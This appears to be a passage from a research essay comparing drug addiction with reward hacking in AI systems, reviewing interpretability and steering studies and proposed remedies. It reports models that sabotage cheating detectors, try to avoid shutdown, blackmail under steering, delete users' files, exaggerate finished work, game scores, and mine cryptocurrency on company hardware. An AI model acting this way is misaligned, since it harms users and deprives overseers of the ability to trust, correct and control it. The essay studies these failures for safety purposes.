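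The researchers' main reply is that their measures agree. They optimised the images only for preference, but the models' ratings of their own happiness also rose, from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7, and their writing became more cheerful. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a network that interprets an image as kittens and smiling families will probably write more cheerfully whether or not it is in a better state. Across 42 models, the average correlation between self-ratings and comparisons was 0.47, although agreement was better in larger models.

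When given a way to end conversations, models also ended unpleasant ones more often. Williams suggests they may just have learned which topics are inappropriate. He adds that the researchers did not test whether models act to get more of a good experience. The repeated-choice experiment looks like such a test, though it can't show whether the models chose the images for their own sake or for the state the images put them in.

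*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) proposes three checks for such claims. Several measures should agree, the state should predict behaviour outside the setting that produced it, and a model fine-tuned to change its state should still differ from the original when both have the same conversation history. The euphorics partly pass the first check, and their small effect on unsafe requests is some evidence that they pass the second. The third does not apply to them, because they leave the model's weights unchanged and their effects end with the conversation.

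However, whether a euphoric feels good matters little for capture, because "wanting" does not require "liking". A model that sacrificed its other aims for an image would be captured even if it felt nothing.

### When cheating spreads

In the experiments with euphorics, gambling and Wordle, the researchers changed what a model saw or could do. In Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues studied what happens when training itself rewards cheating. They gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real programming tasks that they knew allowed those methods. One method was to end the test program early with the signal that means success.

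Around the time the model learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in ways that training had never rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and hid its aims. When the researchers asked it to help write software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

Ordinary safety training, which rewarded the model for good behaviour in chat conversations, fixed only part of the problem. The model then behaved well in similar conversations but continued to misbehave when it worked as an agent on longer tasks.

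Changing the instructions worked much better. During reinforcement learning, the researchers added a line to the prompt that presented cheating as acceptable. The model still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. This method is called inoculation prompting. It seems to work because the model learns only to do what the prompt allows, whereas cheating against its instructions teaches it to see itself as the kind of system that breaks rules.

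If that explanation is right, the amount of reward did not determine how far the misbehaviour spread, since the model cheated almost constantly under both sets of instructions. This pattern is hard to express in Redish's model and is closer to Pickard's account of addiction as an identity.

The spread does not depend on Anthropic's particular training method. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) had already fine-tuned models on written examples of cheating at harmless tasks, such as writing a poem to please a crude grader. One of these models, GPT-4.1, then also misbehaved in unrelated ways, for instance by trying to avoid being shut down. Inoculation prompting is limited because developers can only permit kinds of cheating they expect.

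### How the experiments score on the signs of capture

The table applies the four signs of capture to these experiments.

| Experiment | Strength exceeds benefit | Wins as costs rise | Abilities serve it | Persists after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snake | No | No test | No | No test |
| Repeated hacking | No | Weak evidence | Weak evidence | Weak evidence |
| Gambling | Partly | Partly | Partly | Weak evidence |
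| Euphorics | Unclear | Weak evidence | No test | No test |
| Spread of cheating | No test | No test | Partly | Yes, in agentic tasks |

Repeated hacking doesn't show the first sign, because how much models cheat depends quite closely on how much they stand to gain. In single games, most models cheated more when they had fewer guesses, and so less chance of winning honestly, and cheated less when the file was harder to find. An explicit ban reduced cheating in all five models that Roth and colleagues tested but didn't end it, which is some evidence of persistence. Nobody tested whether a ban would stop a model that had already started to cheat.

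The gambling experiment showed more of the signs of capture than most of the others. The models kept betting as their losses grew, and they revised their goals in ways that kept them playing. But money was the only thing at stake in these games, so betting had no other interest to displace. A player with a single aim and a poor grasp of probability would show much the same signs. The experiment would be a better test of capture if the models needed the money for another task, such as buying supplies for a project.

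The sabotage in Anthropic's study partly helped the model cheat, because it weakened a tool for detecting cheating. Much of the other misbehaviour did not, since helping a malicious user does not raise a score on a programming test. An addict's lies and thefts usually help to get the drug, whereas the model's misbehaviour looks more like a general change of character. Safety training removed the misbehaviour in some situations but not in others.

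None of these experiments gives an agent several established aims and then steadily increases what it must sacrifice to pursue one of them. Ren and colleagues' images would make this fairly easy. Researchers could give an agent a long programming job and let it view a euphoric image whenever it liked, with each viewing deleting some of its finished work. They could then increase the amount deleted until the agent stopped looking. An agent that stopped when each viewing deleted only a little work would have a mild preference, while one that let the whole project fail would be much closer to the monkeys that chose cocaine over food.

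## Measurements inside language models

An animal's behaviour alone often doesn't show which of its motives has changed. If a language model's weights are available, researchers can read every number it computes and change any of them while it runs. They have used this to look for a counterpart to the brain's reward system and to test the effects of strengthening one internal feature.

### Reading a state and changing it

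A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it represents each piece of text as a list of numbers, often several thousand, called activations. In probing, researchers train a small program to predict something from these numbers, such as whether the model will answer a question correctly. If the predictions hold up on new questions, the activations contain information about what is being predicted. But the model may not use that information, so changing the activations that carry it may not change what the model does.

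Steering tests whether an internal state affects what the model does. Researchers choose a direction, which is a list of numbers, one for each activation, and add some multiple of it to the activations while the model runs. To get a direction for sadness, they might average the activations for sad sentences and subtract the average for neutral ones. If the model then behaves differently, the added numbers caused the difference. In the gambling study, adding multiples of the direction that predicted a model's bets did not change the bets. Researchers can also test for causes by setting activations to zero. Since a large enough change in any direction will disrupt a model, these experiments also need random directions of the same size for comparison.

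### Neurons that track success

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for counterparts of the brain's reward cells in several small open models. They trained a probe to predict, before a model began its answer, whether the answer would be right. They then gradually removed the "neurons" (single numbers in the list of activations) that the probe relied on least, and it did about as well with fewer than 1% of them. They call the remaining ones "value neurons", because if a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the value of the model's current state is its chance of being right.

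The predictions were not very accurate. Given one question that a model would get right and one that it would get wrong, the probe gave the first a higher value 67% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Using question length alone gave 62%, so the neurons may partly track how hard a question looks. In a separate test at the end of the model's answer, the probe's figure mostly stayed above 80%.

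Xu and colleagues then set the top 1% of value neurons in one layer to zero.

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| School mathematics | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| Science questions | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| Factual recall, first test | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| Factual recall, second test | 27.2% | 24.2% |

Zeroing the same number of random neurons hardly affected accuracy on competition mathematics, while zeroing the value neurons in another layer cut it to 1.2%. The model evidently needs these neurons to reason, but this doesn't show that they motivate it. The smokers with insula damage lost the urge to smoke but kept their appetite for food, whereas this model lost an ability. Xu and colleagues call the interventions preliminary, partly because the chosen neurons may overlap with neurons with unusually large activations.

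To find "dopamine neurons", they divided each answer into paragraphs and estimated the value at the end of each one by having the model finish the answer several times. If 2 of 10 attempts succeed when started just before a paragraph and 7 of 10 succeed when started just after it, the prediction error for that paragraph is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. They trained a second probe to predict these errors, and it again needed only a small share of the neurons. One of these neurons peaked when the model found the key step in a solution and dipped when it made a mistake.

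The predicted and estimated errors matched only loosely, with a correlation of 0.28 averaged over all the layers of one model. The probe was still useful for choosing between drafts. When it picked the best of four candidate paragraphs at each step, three models solved 72% of competition problems on average, compared with 66% when the choice was random. Xu and colleagues did not remove the dopamine neurons, so there is less evidence about these neurons' effects than about those of the value neurons.

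Value neurons transfer fairly well between related models. The reported overlaps imply that about 44% of the value neurons in a base model were also value neurons after reinforcement learning, compared with 1% expected by chance. The figure was about 38% for two models that different teams had trained from the same base. Many of these neurons are therefore already value neurons before reinforcement learning begins. Xu and colleagues also found value neurons in other model families, although neuron positions don't correspond from one family to another.

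### Why these neurons do not teach the model

In the brain, dopamine changes the strength of connections between cells, so a surprise today can alter what an animal does next week. A dopamine-like neuron in a trained language model doesn't change the model's weights, though it may affect the rest of the answer. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024) reported a form of temporal-difference learning inside such models.

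The weights do change during training, but the training program calculates the changes from an external score, not from the model's own estimate of the prediction error. The surge in Redish's model of addiction therefore has nothing to act on here. If an experimenter forced a dopamine neuron to peak whenever the model mentioned gambling, the model would not value gambling more in its next conversation.

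Xu and colleagues suggest that developers might use their probes to guide further training. The neurons' activity would then help determine how the weights change. A model could earn reward by raising that activity without improving its answers, which would be much closer to what a drug does.

### Linking a neutral reward to good and bad

Training on rewards can draw on broader representations than the task requires. In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) trained language models in a maze made of emoji with no obvious emotional associations, such as a ruler and a card index. Reaching one emoji earned a reward and reaching another brought a penalty. The researchers then extracted one direction from moves that led to the reward and another from those that led to the penalty.

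The reward and penalty directions were nearly opposite. Steering with the penalty direction on unrelated tasks made models describe themselves more negatively, abandon lines of reasoning too often and refuse more requests. Steering had the same effects on models that had never seen the maze, so the training had used an existing representation of things going well or badly. Swapping the rewarded and penalised emoji gave similar results. In a replication, Africa, in *functional-wellbeing*, reports that the representations of reward and penalty rotate into opposition as the model learns the maze.

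A narrow reward can have broad effects in this way, but this is not yet capture, because nothing suggests that the model began to put the rewarded emoji ahead of its other aims. In a discussion of *How's it going*, a summary of the study, Han doubts that the trained model "likes" the emoji outside the maze, and adds that the team did not study this rigorously.

### Choices that follow a hidden state

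In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) tested whether models act on good and bad internal states that have left no trace in the text. They built a direction that runs from passages about states such as dread and frustration to passages about states such as contentment and relief. A model then "visited" two zones with meaningless names, six times each, and wrote a few sentences about every visit. They steered the model along this direction only during its visits to one zone, then stopped steering and asked which zone it would continue in. The model they studied most closely was more likely to choose the steered zone after positive steering and less likely to choose it after negative steering.

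Steering also changed the descriptions, so the models might have chosen a zone because its description sounded nicer. To rule this out, Berg and Kaiser had models write everything without steering, then steered them only while they reprocessed the text about one zone. This kept the words identical in every condition and changed only the cache, which stores a model's intermediate results from text it has processed. Choices still shifted as expected in five of the seven models, and steering along random directions had much smaller effects.

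Animals similarly come to prefer a place where they have received a drug. In the models, though, the preference formed just as readily when the text described another person's visits, and the models predicted that someone who had never been to either zone would share that preference. The steering therefore seems to have made the zone itself look better or worse, rather than leaving the model with a record of how it had felt there.

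This link between hidden state and choice was nearly absent in the base version of one model, OLMo-2-32B, and emerged mainly when developers trained the model on pairs of answers labelled better and worse. The direction barely changed during that training, which suggests that the model learned to act on a representation it already had.

Berg and Kaiser also gave OLMo-2-32B tools for switching the steering on and off. The model removed strong negative steering on about 35% of turns and steering in random directions on about 7%. It switched positive steering on in 13.5% of conversations after being strongly steered that way, compared with 10% after no steering. That difference could easily be due to chance.

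Olds's rats, by contrast, would press a pedal thousands of times an hour. Craving involves repeatedly seeking something, whereas this model mostly got rid of something bad. Repetition also did not make the model more sensitive. More exposures to steering had a larger effect on its choices, but when the total amount of steering stayed the same, one strong exposure tended to have a larger effect than several weak ones. Under incentive sensitization, each exposure should increase the effect of the next.

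### Harmful choices without a search for relief

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) built a direction by contrasting sentences about physical, social and other kinds of pain with sentences about such things as fear, anger and harmless bodily sensations. The direction separated pain from these alternatives in all 25 models they tested. It became more active when users insulted or manipulated the model, but not when users described their own suffering.

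The researchers then steered three models along this direction and had them choose between two buttons. They had fine-tuned the models beforehand not to answer that an AI has no feelings, so the released versions may behave differently. The table shows how often the middle-sized model (32 billion parameters) chose the harmful button.

| Harmful button and its alternative | No steering | Random directions | Sadness | Pain |
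|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos, or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos, or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete its own weights, or turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 36% | 88% |
| Delete the user's photos, or delete their spam | 0% | 19% | 61% | 94% |

The model was not trying to end its pain. When it could choose between a button described as relieving its pain with no drawback and a button that did nothing, it chose relief 56% of the time under pain steering, compared with 86% without steering. Describing the button that deleted the photos as also relieving pain lowered how often the model chose it from 75% to 55%. The researchers also found no sign of relief-seeking in tests with other models and tools, though some of those models may not have been able to detect the relief.

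A person with a craving feels drawn to a particular thing and will go out of their way to get it, but the steered model had no such goal. The result also differs from Hogarth's account of addiction, in which distress makes people place more value on whatever might relieve it.

Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that steering makes consequences matter less in the model's choices. This resembles the weakened response to threats in some of the mice, but it can't be the full explanation. If the photos had merely stopped mattering in the model's choices, we would expect it to delete them about as often as it turned on a lamp, yet it deleted them 83% of the time. Something must also have pushed it towards the harmful button. When the researchers asked which button was better to press and which was worse, the steered model answered both questions with the harmful one on 52% of prompts. It may have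 been drawn to whichever option sounded more painful, without preferring the outcome.

The steered model answered factual questions as accurately as before, so the steering did not make it generally incompetent. But the effect required a steering strength within a narrow range. At half the strength, most choices stayed close to normal, and at one and a half times the strength, choices depended on which button the prompt listed first.

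Ordinary conversation did not have the same effect. The researchers replayed 140 conversations in which users insulted, manipulated or dismissed the model, treatment that raises activity along the pain direction. In 560 first choices, the model never chose to delete the photos. Removing the direction did not visibly change how 24 of the 25 models responded to hostile users, although they had shown little distress to begin with.

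### Turning up one feature by hand

The best-known case of a single feature dominating a model's behavior is Anthropic's May 2024 demonstration with Claude 3 Sonnet. Its researchers had found a feature that responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it. When they fixed the feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Anthropic let the public talk to a version of this model for a day. When asked how to spend $10, it suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

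Researchers have since amplified features that are more like motives or moods than topics such as the bridge. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* describes a 2026 study in which steering a Claude model towards desperation raised its rate of blackmail in a test from 22% to 72%, and its rate of reward hacking from 5% to 70%. The model's task and situation stayed the same throughout.

These experiments show that one feature can outweigh the others if the experimenter holds it high enough. This is not very surprising, because many features contribute to each choice, and multiplying any one of them enough will usually decide it. The experimenter is in effect manually setting kappa, the gain in Zhang and colleagues' model of craving, and the feature returns to normal when they stop.

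Events within a conversation can make a model misbehave without any steering. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* reports that repeatedly rejecting the answers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, made it express more frustration and break rules more often. The rate at which it looked at an answer key rose by 38 percentage points. Further training reduced the frustration and the rule-breaking. The results are preliminary, and frustration may not explain the rule-breaking, because looking up the right answer is also a practical response when honest answers keep failing.

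### When training strengthens a feature

In 2025, researchers at OpenAI came closer to showing domination produced by training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on narrow sets of bad examples, such as incorrect health advice, and the model began to misbehave in unrelated ways. They compared its activations before and after fine-tuning and found a feature that training had strengthened. They called it a "toxic persona" because, in the original model, it responded most to quotations from morally dubious characters. Steering the original model towards the feature made it misbehave, and steering the fine-tuned model away from it reduced the misbehaviour.

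Here training strengthened the feature, without an experimenter keeping it artificially high, and the feature influenced choices far outside the training examples. This resembles capture much more than the Golden Gate demonstration does. But the feature grew because all the examples pushed the model in the same direction, and there is no sign that its own activity made it grow further. It was also easy to correct, since a few hundred examples of good behaviour largely restored the model.

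Researchers have found representations of likely success, and of things going well or badly, and altering these representations changes what a model does. They have not found a reward circuit that grows with use while the model's other values weaken. This is not strong evidence that no such circuit exists, because the studies examined finished models or compared a few stages of training, and none tracked several competing values throughout a long run of reinforcement learning. The saved versions of o3 that Højmark and colleagues studied would be a good place to look, since the model's honesty came to depend increasingly on what the grader rewarded.

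## Direct comparisons of addicts with AI systems

Addicts might also show how a system with one dominant goal would behave, whatever made that goal dominant. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner make the fullest case for this in *Drug addicts and deceptively aligned agents*, an essay from about 2021. Mir-Montazeri had treated addicts on a psychiatric ward. The essay describes a young man called Dave, who began taking drugs, mostly heroin, at 14 and became homeless after fights with his family about it. Every so often he came back in tears and asked to sleep on the couch. Each time, his family took him in, and after a few days he disappeared with their money and anything valuable he could carry.

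Writers on AI safety had mostly reasoned about imaginary machines, such as one that sacrifices everything else to make more paperclips. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner argue that severe addicts are a real approximation of such a machine. Addicts first take a drug for a purpose, such as easing pain, and later want it for its own sake. They lose interest in food, sex and old friends, pursue several goals that would help almost any single-minded agent, and deceive the people whose help they need.

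### How single-minded addicts are

Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner created Dave by combining several patients' stories and changing details to protect their privacy, so perhaps no patient did everything that Dave does. Doctors on a psychiatric ward also see an unusual group of addicts. Most people who become dependent on cocaine eventually recover, and even patients often respond to small payments for staying off a drug. Researchers can get a broader picture from anthropology, whose main contribution to the subject, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology, is detailed accounts of drug users' everyday lives.

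Clinical stories can show that some people behave like Dave, but not how common such people are or how much of their behaviour comes from the drug rather than from homelessness or other illness.

Even Dave is a poor match for the paperclip machine. If his thefts paid for a week of heroin but lost him a place to sleep for the winter, an agent that wanted as much heroin as possible over its lifetime would not have stolen the money. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner accept that addicts are somewhat short-sighted, and claim only that they try to maximise their drug use, not that they do it well. But the paperclip machine is dangerous largely because it plans far ahead. Dave's behaviour fits Ainslie's account of temporary preferences at least as well as it fits the comparison with the machine.

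### Resources, methods and stable goals

Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner consider five of these intermediate goals and attribute three to addicts: acquiring resources, improving their methods, and keeping their final goal from changing. They do not attribute the other two, self-preservation and improving their own thinking, to addicts.

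Like anyone with an expensive habit, addicts have to find money, and they have to work out how to get drugs. But they tend to use up their savings and other people's goodwill faster than they replace them, whereas Bostrom's agent would build up its resources.

The case for stable goals is weaker, and Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner call it a stretch. They point out that drug users often spend time with other users, who reinforce the habit, though probably nobody joins such a group to keep wanting the drug. *The Importance of Self-Narration in Recovery from Addiction* (McConnell and Snoek, 2018) draws on interviews with addicted people to describe a similar process, in which people come to identify with the parts of their life story that others keep confirming. Recovery can then seem implausible and alien, even to someone who dislikes being an addict, so an addiction can remain stable without anyone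 trying to protect it.

Many addicts try to get rid of their desire for the drug, as drinkers who take disulfiram do. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to work out what an agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to do, and found a bias towards preserving those desires, as Bostrom had predicted. Addicts are composite minds, unlike the paperclip machine, and those who want to stop wanting the drug go against this prediction, probably because the drug has not displaced all their other values.

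Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner noted that examples of such intermediate goals in AI were still hypothetical. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* describes a real example. In December 2025, researchers at Alibaba reported that one of their agents had connected to an outside address and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. The agent acquired resources, but it could have done so without one value overriding its others.

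### Why addicts lie

An addict often needs shelter, money or a prescription from people who want them to stop using drugs. Those people will help only if they believe the addict shares their aim, so the addict pretends to share it until the help arrives. If this explanation is right, addicts should lie mainly when they have something to gain, and Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner report that they appear to.

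The comparison is strongest here because it requires only a conflict of aims and someone who can withhold help, not a single-minded addict. An AI system would be in a similar position if its developers would retrain it after discovering what it wanted. But Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner don't think addicts fit the technical idea of deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well during training to stop its developers from changing its goals. Addicts face no immediate threat of having their goals changed.

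Current models mislead people. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that they exaggerate their work, fail to mention problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on large or difficult tasks. Training could produce this behavior without any hidden aim, if graders gave higher marks to work that only looked complete. Doctors who treat addiction learn to rely on what patients do rather than what they say, and this is also a good approach to testing AI, whatever causes the deception.

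### When a measure comes apart from its goal

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) offers a more general account that covers both addicts and AI systems. In 1902, French officials in Hanoi tried to reduce the number of rats by paying residents for each rat's tail. People soon noticed tailless rats in the city, and some residents bred rats to collect the payment. John and colleagues call this proxy failure, meaning that a measure no longer tracks the goal it stands for.

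They argue that pressure towards proxy failure arises when rewards or selection depend on a measure and there are ways to raise that measure without serving the goal. In the brain, dopamine is a measure of value, and the goal is the person's wellbeing. Drugs raise dopamine without improving wellbeing, so the brain strengthens drug-related actions at the expense of others. This can happen without any part of the brain cheating on purpose. Similarly, an AI system's training score can rise without the system doing what its developers intended.

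Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* uses a simple model to examine when optimising a proxy does harm. Suppose someone values happiness, x, and beauty, y, equally, so the total value is x + y. Limited resources mean that 2<sup>x</sup> + 2<sup>y</sup> can't exceed 20, and neither quantity can fall below 0. The best choice is about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Someone who maximised happiness alone would let beauty fall to 0 and reach a total of about 4.25. That is a loss if they started with 3 of each, but a small gain if they started with 2 of each.

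The floor under beauty limits the damage. If beauty could fall to −5, happiness would rise only to 4.32, and the total would be −0.68. Developers could set a similar floor by not letting any other score make up for honesty below a certain standard, though they would have to measure honesty well enough to enforce it.

John and colleagues stress that the pressure does not always lead to failure. The risk of bankruptcy limits how far a company's performance targets can stray from profit. People restrain their own drug use, helped by laws and social norms. Economists conclude that employers should attach weaker rewards to a measure when it captures the goal poorly. For AI, this suggests training less intensively on scores that are easy to game. Customers also discourage open cheating by abandoning models that do it, but they can't punish cheating they don't notice.

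Proxy failure can happen without capture. The residents of Hanoi could farm rats for money and still care about everything they had cared about before. The theory explains why a model might learn something its developers did not intend, but not why one of the model's own values would override the rest.

### Loss of ability

Severe addiction tends to reduce a person's cognitive ability, and Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner think this limits the harm an addict can do. AI has no such limit by default. If training rewards a model for succeeding at difficult tasks, the model may become more capable as its pursuit of reward grows stronger.

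The effect depends on how the model gets its reward. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. The agents also had three artificial needs that grew over time, and they earned extra reward for relieving them by exploring, picking things up and opening doors. When these were the only ways to relieve the needs, the agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs. When Metoyer added a single action that relieved all three needs at once, they learned it in only 2 of 80.

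An agent could earn the most reward by pressing the button once or twice and still reaching the goal. An agent that never finished the task could earn at most 0.75 per attempt, and in every layout Metoyer checked, some way of finishing earned more. But the agents never found the best strategies, and their choices stayed close to random.

These agents failed to gain an ability, whereas an addict may lose one they already had. Easy reward early in training can make a system harmless by keeping it incompetent, but developers would probably discard it. A model that already had useful skills, or that needed skill to cheat, would be more dangerous. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner mention giving an AI less computing power as it accumulates reward. That would imitate the limit on addicts, but it would also penalise honest success.

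### Tolerance and withdrawal

Sacco (2024) explains in *It's the biology, stupid! Proxy failures in economic decision making* that bodies anticipate their needs and keep adjusting the levels they try to maintain. This helps explain tolerance and withdrawal. Suppose a drug raises some signal in the body by 10 units, and the body learns to lower it by 10 whenever it expects the drug. The usual dose then has no net effect, so the user needs more. If the user skips a dose, the signal falls to 10 below normal, and taking the drug brings relief.

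A trained network has no body to keep in balance, and the nearest equivalent is the moving baseline in some training methods. If a model's average score rises from 0.5 to 0.9, another score of 0.9 no longer strengthens the behaviour that produced it, and a score of 0.5 now counts as −0.4. But this affects only how the training program updates the weights. The model keeps working without ever higher scores and does not deteriorate when the scores stop. Metoyer's agents had something like hunger, but pressing the button did not make their needs grow faster, so they did not develop tolerance.

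### Drugs and scores

A drug bypasses the senses and acts on the brain directly, whereas a reward hack usually earns its score from a grader that examines the work and applies its rules as written. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) points out that the remedy for ordinary reward hacking is a better measure, while the remedy for wireheading is a design that keeps the reward out of the agent's control. Rats that stimulated their own brains are a closer match for wireheading, because the electrodes bypassed their senses. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) instead presents them as an example of specification gaming, another name for reward hacking.

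Gambling resembles most reward hacks more than heroin does, because a slot machine rewards its player through ordinary sights and sounds. Che and Wu (2026), in *Greed Is Learned*, studied agents that could see their own payoff, which in practice might be a balance or a dashboard score. After reinforcement learning, an agent pursued the displayed payoff at the expense of its real task, even in areas it had not trained on. Che and Wu call such an agent "addicted". Its behaviour looks like an addict's response to a drug cue, but the agent may simply have learned that the displayed number determines its reward.

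### Learning, copying and restoring

Each dose can deepen an addict's habit, but a deployed model's weights are fixed, so using it can't deepen its habits unless developers train on its output. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a case where OpenAI did this. OpenAI wanted to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality, and the system that scored its answers happened to favour mentions of goblins and similar creatures. The trained models mentioned them more often, and OpenAI used some of their answers to train new models, several of which became fixated on creatures. This habit was mostly harmless, but a more serious one could spread in the same way.

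Developers can also copy a model, inspect it and go back to an earlier version. Højmark and colleagues gave copies of the same model different beliefs about what its grader rewarded, which nobody could do with a patient. Restoring an earlier version would remove a bad habit completely, if developers noticed it and had saved a version from before it began. But every copy of a faulty model has the same fault. Correcting one disposition may also disturb others, because a network stores its dispositions in shared parameters, whereas human drives depend on partly separate circuits.

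The table summarises how closely the main features of addiction match what happens in trained networks.

| Feature of addiction | Mechanism in the brain | Nearest counterpart in a trained network | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug value that keeps growing | Dopamine surge that learning may not cancel | Fault that adds to the error signal in training | Weak |
| Wanting set off by cues | Sensitised response to drug cues | Pursuit of a displayed payoff | Moderate |
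| Loss of other interests | Lower sensitivity to ordinary rewards | Dispositions that training no longer reinforces | Moderate, but untested |
| Tolerance and withdrawal | Bodily adjustment to the drug | Moving baseline in training | Very weak |
| Loss of ability | Damage from long-term drug use | Failure to learn a task when easy reward is available | Weak |
| Deception | Planning around what others believe | Exaggerated claims about finished work | Moderate in behaviour, unclear in motive |
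| Relapse | Lasting memories and responses to cues | Misbehaviour that returns in situations safety training missed | Moderate |

### Blocking the reward

Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner also look for AI counterparts to treatments for addiction. Naltrexone blocks the brain's opioid receptors, so opioids no longer cause the usual euphoria. It also blocks the opioids that the body releases during enjoyable activities. The AI counterpart would be finding and editing the part of a model that represents reward.

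Researchers at OpenAI have come close to this kind of blocking by steering a fine-tuned model away from the "toxic persona" feature, which reduced its misbehaviour. But editing a model can have much worse side effects than naltrexone does. When Xu and colleagues disabled the value neurons in one model, its accuracy on competition mathematics fell by about half. Blocking is therefore more promising for a narrow harmful feature than for something like a general reward system.

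### Offering a substitute

Methadone satisfies an opioid addict's craving with less euphoria and less harm. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes something similar for AI. If a model wants high scores, developers could promise it a near-maximum score on every task unless they caught it undermining their control. They would lose little by doing this, because they could compute the promised score without updating the deployed model.

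Suppose the guaranteed score is worth 99% as much to the model as the best outcome it could get by subverting its developers, and the model is 90% confident they will keep their promise. Cooperating is then worth 0.99 × 0.9, or about 0.89. If getting caught is worth nothing to the model, subversion is the better choice only if its chance of success is above about 89%. If the model is only 50% confident in the promise, that threshold falls to about 50%.

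The evidence so far is very limited. In a trial with Claude 4.6 Opus, the model generally denied having preferences of its own. In one of two attempts it reluctantly chose a donation to charity, and in the other it rejected both options. Redwood Research warns that satisfying a desire for score could give more influence to a worse motive, such as a desire for power. A satisfied model might also try less hard. Metoyer's agents give some reason to worry about this, but they could satisfy themselves at any point during training. These rewards would come during deployment and depend on good conduct.

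Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* suggests preparing the substitute in advance. Developers would give a model a fairly harmless desire to score well on its current task, hoping that any cheating during training would strengthen that desire and not something worse. During deployment, they would tell the model that it already had the maximum score. Experiments are under way, but the essay reports no results. Methadone also binds tightly to opioid receptors, so heroin taken afterwards has less effect. Telling a model that it has the maximum score has no comparable blocking effect, and works only if the model believes it.

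### Appealing to other values

In one kind of motivational interviewing, a patient chooses cards that name values such as love, honesty and success, then explains why they matter. The therapist hopes the patient will notice how drug use conflicts with these values. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner suggest building such values into AI, but admit that doing so is essentially the whole problem of alignment.

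The treatment can work only if the other values are still there. Redwood Research cites evidence that motivations a model learns early can partly survive later training, but also that they may not carry over to new situations. Telling a model during training that cheating is acceptable has limited the spread of misbehaviour, but models trained this way still cheat on some tasks.

### Peer groups

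Groups like Alcoholics Anonymous give people role models and hold them accountable without judging them as harshly as relatives might. For AI, Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner imagine several systems monitoring one another for signs of misalignment. They offer no evidence that this works, and it would work only if most of the systems were aligned most of the time.

The proposal covers accountability but not how other people can help a recovering addict see themselves differently, which McConnell and Snoek's interviews suggest is important. Models do influence one another when developers train one on another's answers, but the spread of goblins shows that this can pass on bad habits as easily as good ones.

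### Limiting access

Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner think the most promising way to reduce addiction is prevention, such as limiting access to alcohol and restricting its advertising. Prevention's counterpart in AI has the best experimental support of these proposals. When Metoyer penalized agents 0.1 for each press of the button, they learned the task in every run. With a penalty of 0.01, they learned it in only 3 of 20 runs.

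Developers rarely know all the ways a model can cheat in training. According to *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, a researcher at Anthropic described making training tasks harder to cheat on as the company's main defence against reward hacking. As an example of how difficult this is, the essay reports that OpenAI checked part of a widely used set of programming tasks and found that 18.8% of those it checked had tests for features the instructions never mentioned. A model training on such a task might be able to pass only by finding out what the tests contained. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) adds that when developers fix one way of gaming a score, models tend to find another that nobody is monitoring.

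Removing every rewarded cheat may not be enough either. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* describes an experiment in which researchers told a model that it could write code to suit faulty tests, then collected its solutions to programming problems. They removed every solution that cheated in this way and trained a model on the rest. That model cheated far more often than before, perhaps because the reasoning behind the honest solutions still contained the impulse to cheat.
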